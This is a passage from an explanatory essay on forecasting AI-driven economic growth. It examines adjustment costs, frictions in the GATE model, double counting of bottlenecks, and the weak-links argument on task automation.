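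National data are still the most likely to include economy-wide frictions. Someone who starts from them and then lowers the growth forecast for slow adoption or scarce skilled workers counts those frictions twice, unless she expects them to get worse. They may well get worse, since the American economy has never grown by 30 per cent in a year.

### A cost that slow growth hides

Firms that expand quickly pay more for each addition. They pay overtime, hire people who still need training and bid against each other for the same cranes. Economists call these adjustment costs and usually assume that they are convex, which means that they rise faster than the rate of expansion. A common formula for the yearly cost, as a share of the capital stock, is

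(φ/2) × g²

where g is the growth rate of capital and φ (phi) sets how severe the cost is. If φ is 2, the cost is 0.09 per cent of capital at 3 per cent growth and 9 per cent of capital at 30 per cent growth. Growth is ten times as fast, and the cost is a hundred times as high. In an economy whose capital is worth three times its annual output, the cost rises from about 0.3 per cent of output to 27 per cent.

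Data from a slow-growing economy therefore provide little information about φ. The GATE paper cites research whose estimates range from about 0.1 to 10, depending on the data and the exact formula.

| Growth of capital | Cost if φ is 0.1 | Cost if φ is 2 | Cost if φ is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 0.005% of capital | 0.09% | 0.45% |
| 12% a year | 0.07% | 1.4% | 7.2% |
| 30% a year | 0.45% | 9% | 45% |

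The whole range covers less than half a per cent of capital at 3 per cent growth, so errors in measuring capital could easily obscure it. If growth rises to 30 per cent, the same range runs from a minor cost to one larger than most economies could afford.

The growth rate in the 12 per cent row is roughly the peak rate of the East Asian economies in the twentieth century. We should be able to learn more about φ from their records than from American data, but those countries could import machines from the rest of the world, while a world economy growing at that rate would have to make all its own.

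Adjustment costs justify a discount because they remove a larger share of growth when the economy grows faster. Suppose the adjustment-cost parameter, φ, is 2. An economy that sets aside enough resources to grow by 3 per cent without adjustment costs actually grows by 2.9 per cent, losing about 3 per cent of its growth. One that sets aside enough to grow by 30 per cent grows by 24 per cent, losing about 19 per cent. Because the historical data already include the smaller loss, the correction factor is 0.81/0.97, or 0.83. Counting that loss twice would give 0.81, which makes almost no difference. The uncertainty about φ matters far more. With φ at 10, the faster-growing economy would grow by 16 per cent instead of 24.

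The answer also depends on whether the cost applies only to growth in capital or to all investment. In GATE, firms also pay it when they replace worn-out equipment. With the model's default values, the cost is then 0.45 per cent of capital at 3 per cent growth, and it rises about 15-fold at 30 per cent growth instead of a hundredfold. Under that assumption, slow-growth data contain more of the friction, which leaves less to add.

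### How GATE represents frictions

In GATE, investment pays for chips and for research into better hardware and software. These raise effective compute, which lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy. Output then rises, and some of the increase goes into further investment. An imaginary planner chooses the investments that give people the most valuable consumption over time. Consumption and investment together can't exceed total output, but the model has no prices, wages or interest rates.

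The table lists the main frictions. The last column compares each with the history behind it.

| Friction | Where the value comes from | How the model counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding ordinary capital | British data for 1970–2000 | Once, but far outside the growth rates in the data |
| Expanding the stock of AI chips | Construction times of chip factories, and a judgement about steepness | Probably twice in part |
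| Turning research money into research labour | An assumed factor of 0.35 | Still counted after AI has replaced the researchers |
| Chips wearing out | Failures in one supercomputer, 2012–2019 | Once |
| Workers changing tasks | Two extremes: free movement or none | Absent by default |
| Firms taking time to adopt AI | No value | Absent |
| Building power supply | No separate value | Absent until computing approaches a limit set by heat |

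For ordinary capital, the model's equivalent of φ is 1. For AI chips, GATE uses a steeper formula, with an exponent of 4 instead of 2 and a timescale of two years. An economy that only replaces failed chips then pays about 2.3 times their basic price. This rises to about 10 times if the stock doubles every year and about 71 times if it grows tenfold every year.

GATE probably counts part of the friction twice through its basic chip price. It bases that price on the $30,000 to $40,000 that a small buyer paid for a single H100, a leading Nvidia AI chip. A small buyer pays the market price, which presumably already reflected how hard it was for the whole industry to expand. GATE then multiplies this price by a factor that equals 1 only if nobody is buying chips. A modeller can avoid the double count by dividing the observed price by the factor for the growth rate at the time. If the stock of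 chips was doubling each year and the price fully reflected that difficulty, tenfold growth would make chips about 7 times as expensive as the observed price, not 71 times.

GATE's starting values suggest that the problem is large. The model sets initial spending on AI hardware at $200 billion a year and the initial stock at 10^28 operations a year. According to the formula, that spending buys chips worth only about $13 billion at the basic price. The modellers had lowered their estimate of the stock tenfold because not all hardware is available for AI, but even with the original estimate the chips are worth only about $52 billion.

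The deduction of 30 per cent a year for chip failure doesn't double count, because it comes from physical failures alone. The GATE paper justifies a fast rate of depreciation partly by saying that new chips make old ones obsolete, but the model already represents this progress by making each new chip more efficient, so a deduction for obsolescence would count it twice. The chips in the Titan supercomputer lasted 2.8 years on average, though this figure may be too pessimistic, since their replacements often lasted more than three.

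### Research returns in GATE

GATE measures research input in money, but the software estimates it relies on were based on counts of people or tests. To convert between them, the modellers assume that 1 per cent more spending yields only 0.35 per cent more research labour. They multiply a λ of 0.4 by 0.35 to get 0.14, and leave β unchanged. This lowers r from 1.25 to 0.44 for software and from 5.2 to 1.8 for hardware.

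The conversion makes sense if talented researchers are scarce and extra money mainly raises their pay, a general-equilibrium friction that a count of researchers doesn't capture. But the model then fits the past only if research spending grew almost three times as fast as the number of researchers. And if the hardware estimate of 5.2 already measured research input in money, applying the 0.35 to it counts the scarcity of researchers twice.

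After AI takes over research, the factor is harder to defend. A company that wants more AI researchers needs more computing power, but it doesn't have to outbid rivals for a fixed number of people. GATE already accounts for the difficulty of adding computing power through its steep cost of expanding the chip stock. The paper describes lower values of λ as representing research that depends on people, and notes that people matter less as automation proceeds. Yet it keeps the factor at 0.35 throughout. Removing the factor at full automation would return the software r to 1.25.

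### Results with the frictions switched on

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that in GATE's default run the world economy grows by more than 20 per cent a year once AI can do 30 per cent of tasks, and by more than 30 per cent once it can do roughly 50 to 70 per cent. Growth reaches 23 per cent in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely.

They therefore added three optional frictions:

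- Companies invest less in research because they capture only part of its benefits.
- Investors don't know how much work AI will be able to automate. In the test, they see an even chance that automation stops at 30 per cent of tasks.
- Workers whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks.

With all three switched on, growth is 12 per cent when AI can do 40 per cent of tasks and still exceeds 30 per cent around full automation. These results don't measure the effect of adjustment costs, because the formulas for expanding capital and chips apply in both runs. A modeller would have to run GATE without those costs to measure it.

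The first add-on has its own risk of double counting. The model's constant for research productivity comes from actual spending and progress, so it already reflects the research that companies chose to do. The add-on should therefore lower only the benefit that investors expect, not the progress that a given amount of spending produces. The GATE paper describes it in both ways.

The third add-on is deliberately extreme, but the default of instant movement is extreme in the other direction. GATE also uses long-run studies of whole economies to set how easily one task can replace another. Firms and workers in those studies had years to adapt. A transition that takes only a few years would probably allow less substitution, and none of the add-ons corrects for this.

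In the default run, the best level of investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24 per cent of world output. The first two add-ons together lower it to 15 per cent, still far above actual investment. Potlogea and Ho suggest several explanations, including fear of regulation and doubts about robotics, but can't say which matters most. The gap could come from a friction missing from the model or from investors who don't believe the model's forecast. Only a missing friction would justify forecasting slower growth after AI had proved its value.

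They also worry that adding bottlenecks until the forecast looks reasonable would force the model to give the answer they wanted. A friction chosen that way may well already be reflected in the data. Epoch AI advises users to rely on GATE for broad patterns and warns that its numbers are much less reliable.

### The weak-links argument

The best-known argument for slow growth is that the tasks people still do could hold back everything else, and it doesn't depend on adjustment costs. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made this argument in a 2019 paper that treated AI as the latest step in a long process of automation. Charles Jones, whose law of motion most takeoff models use, has since developed the idea with Christopher Tonetti.

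They call essential tasks weak links. If no amount of one task can make up for the lack of another, total output can't exceed what the scarcest task allows. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ (sigma), to 0.3. If machines suddenly did a set of tasks in unlimited quantity, and those tasks had accounted for a share s of the economy's costs, output would be multiplied by

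(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of the American economy, so unlimited software would raise output by about 1 per cent. Cognitive work accounts for about a third, and an unlimited supply of it would raise output by less than a fifth. With GATE's elasticity of about 0.61, the same formula puts the gain from unlimited cognitive work at 87 per cent, which is more than three years of growth at 20 per cent a year. This helps explain why the two models disagree.

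The formula includes an implicit friction because it holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so displaced workers add nothing to output. If all cognitive workers could move to other jobs and do them equally well, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48 per cent. A forecaster who starts from the formula's smaller figure and then deducts for workers who struggle to change jobs counts their idleness twice.

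### Whether past growth already reflects weak links

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 per cent of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. If automation had stopped in 1950 while machines kept improving at their historical rate, at least 87 per cent of later productivity growth would not have happened. Weak links held the economy back throughout the period while automation steadily removed some of them, so national growth data contain both effects.

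A modeller who extrapolates American growth therefore shouldn't subtract anything for weak links unless she thinks the balance between how fast machines improve and how fast they take over new tasks will change. If machines improve much faster but take over new tasks at the old rate, the remaining tasks become a bigger obstacle. If AI takes over tasks faster than earlier machines did, the obstacle shrinks, and it disappears after full automation.

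Someone who starts from progress in AI software has the opposite problem. r describes how quickly software improves, not how much a better program adds to national output, so she needs to include weak links when she converts one into the other. Jones and Tonetti do something similar in two scenarios, where they first estimate how fast machines improve at individual tasks and then let weak links limit how much the economy gains.

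| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machine productivity growth above that of workers | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Economic growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later economic growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Near 10% by 2040 |

In the second scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In both scenarios, every dollar of investment adds a full dollar of capital however fast the economy grows, so neither includes adjustment costs. Adding them to the second scenario would be legitimate. With φ at 2 and growth at 10 per cent, they would equal about 1 per cent of capital a year.

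Changing σ alone would not be valid, because Jones and Tonetti infer how fast machines improved from observed growth, and that inference depends on how strongly weak links held growth back. With σ at 0.5, machines must have improved faster than workers by 6.2 points a year rather than 3.6. A critic who thinks 0.3 is too low therefore has to recalculate the rate of machine improvement as well as σ, just as a modeller who changes λ has to change β.

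The historical data are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated in each period, and call this a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, the advantage of machines over workers in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and most of the case for automation as the main source of growth disappears.

Critics mainly dispute how soon the weak links will disappear. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth can't accelerate much until machines do the vast majority of the tasks that hold it back. A blog post written after a talk by Jones, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), cites 13 per cent growth by 2040 in his fastest scenario but argues for at least 30 per cent, because automation will come earlier than he assumes. As in the debate over Amdahl's law, a modeller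 who delays full automation because one task is hard to automate shouldn't also use that task to slow growth after full automation.

### Old frictions that AI could remove

National growth data also reflect obstacles that AI might reduce. It takes about two decades to raise and educate a worker, and each new worker has to learn the job separately. A company that has trained one AI system can run as many copies as its chips allow. Potlogea and Ho think the main lesson of the research on explosive growth is that AI labour is far easier to accumulate than human labour. GATE's human labour force grows by only 0.25 per cent a year by default.

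A forecast based on past national growth therefore needs an upward correction, at least for tasks that AI can do, because the time needed to expand and train the human workforce slowed that growth. Copies of an AI still need chips and electricity, so hardware becomes the scarce input instead of people. The forecast would be too high if the modeller removed the workforce friction without adding the cost of expanding hardware, and too low if the modeller counted both.

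AI could also shorten the delays behind φ, for instance by designing factories or training construction workers, which people did in the economies used to estimate φ. But AI would not make concrete dry faster, and each building site would still need people until robots can do construction work.

### Chips, power and adoption

A shortage of chip factories is the clearest example of a temporary shortage. *GATE* bases its two-year timescale on a study of 635 factory projects between 1990 and 2020. The study found that they took between 1.6 and 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. A shortage of memory chips should also ease once manufacturers have had time to build more factories. But the projects in the study didn't all compete for the same lithography machines, chemicals and specialist builders at once. If every manufacturer expanded together, new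 factories could take longer than two years.

Electricity has a temporary limit and a much higher lasting one, which is set by heat. GATE's central estimate is that computing could use about a hundred times as much energy as the world uses today before the heat became a problem. Its most pessimistic estimate limits computing to today's world energy use and assumes less efficient chips, but that would still allow almost 300,000 times as much computing as all the world's AI hardware could do in 2023. So heat is no reason to discount a forecast for the next few years.

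Long before that, data centres have to wait for power stations and grid connections. GATE has no separate delay for power. Its timescale comes from chip factories, so the model is too optimistic wherever a data centre waits longer for power than for chips. If chips take longer, adding the full wait for power would count the same waiting time twice.

AI adoption has hardly shown up in national statistics yet. Korinek and colleagues note that AI's effects on the American labour market have been fairly muted even though measured use has grown rapidly. They say this could mean either that the effects will stay modest or that a much larger change has only just begun. Slow gains would last throughout the forecast in the first case but would be only an initial delay in the second.

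GATE counts a task as automated as soon as AI can do it, so it needs a discount for slow adoption. Jones and Tonetti count the tasks that firms had handed to machines, so their historical rate already includes the usual delay. Korinek and colleagues make adoption an explicit input, alongside the share of tasks AI affects and the gain on each task. If AI affects 40 per cent of work, firms use it for a quarter of that work and each use saves 30 per cent, the overall saving is about 3 per cent. A modeller who takes the 3 per cent from national data and then multiplies it by a quarter counts slow adoption twice and gets less than 1 per cent.

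Prices can help distinguish a temporary shortage from a lasting limit. If high prices for memory or power lead to new construction and then fall, the shortage was temporary. If they stay high after companies have had time to build, something else is scarce. For a takeoff, though, the length of the forecast period matters as much as the cause of the shortage. Davidson and Houlden's median forecast fits three years of AI progress into six months, and a chip factory started on the first day would produce its first chips more than a year after those six months ended.
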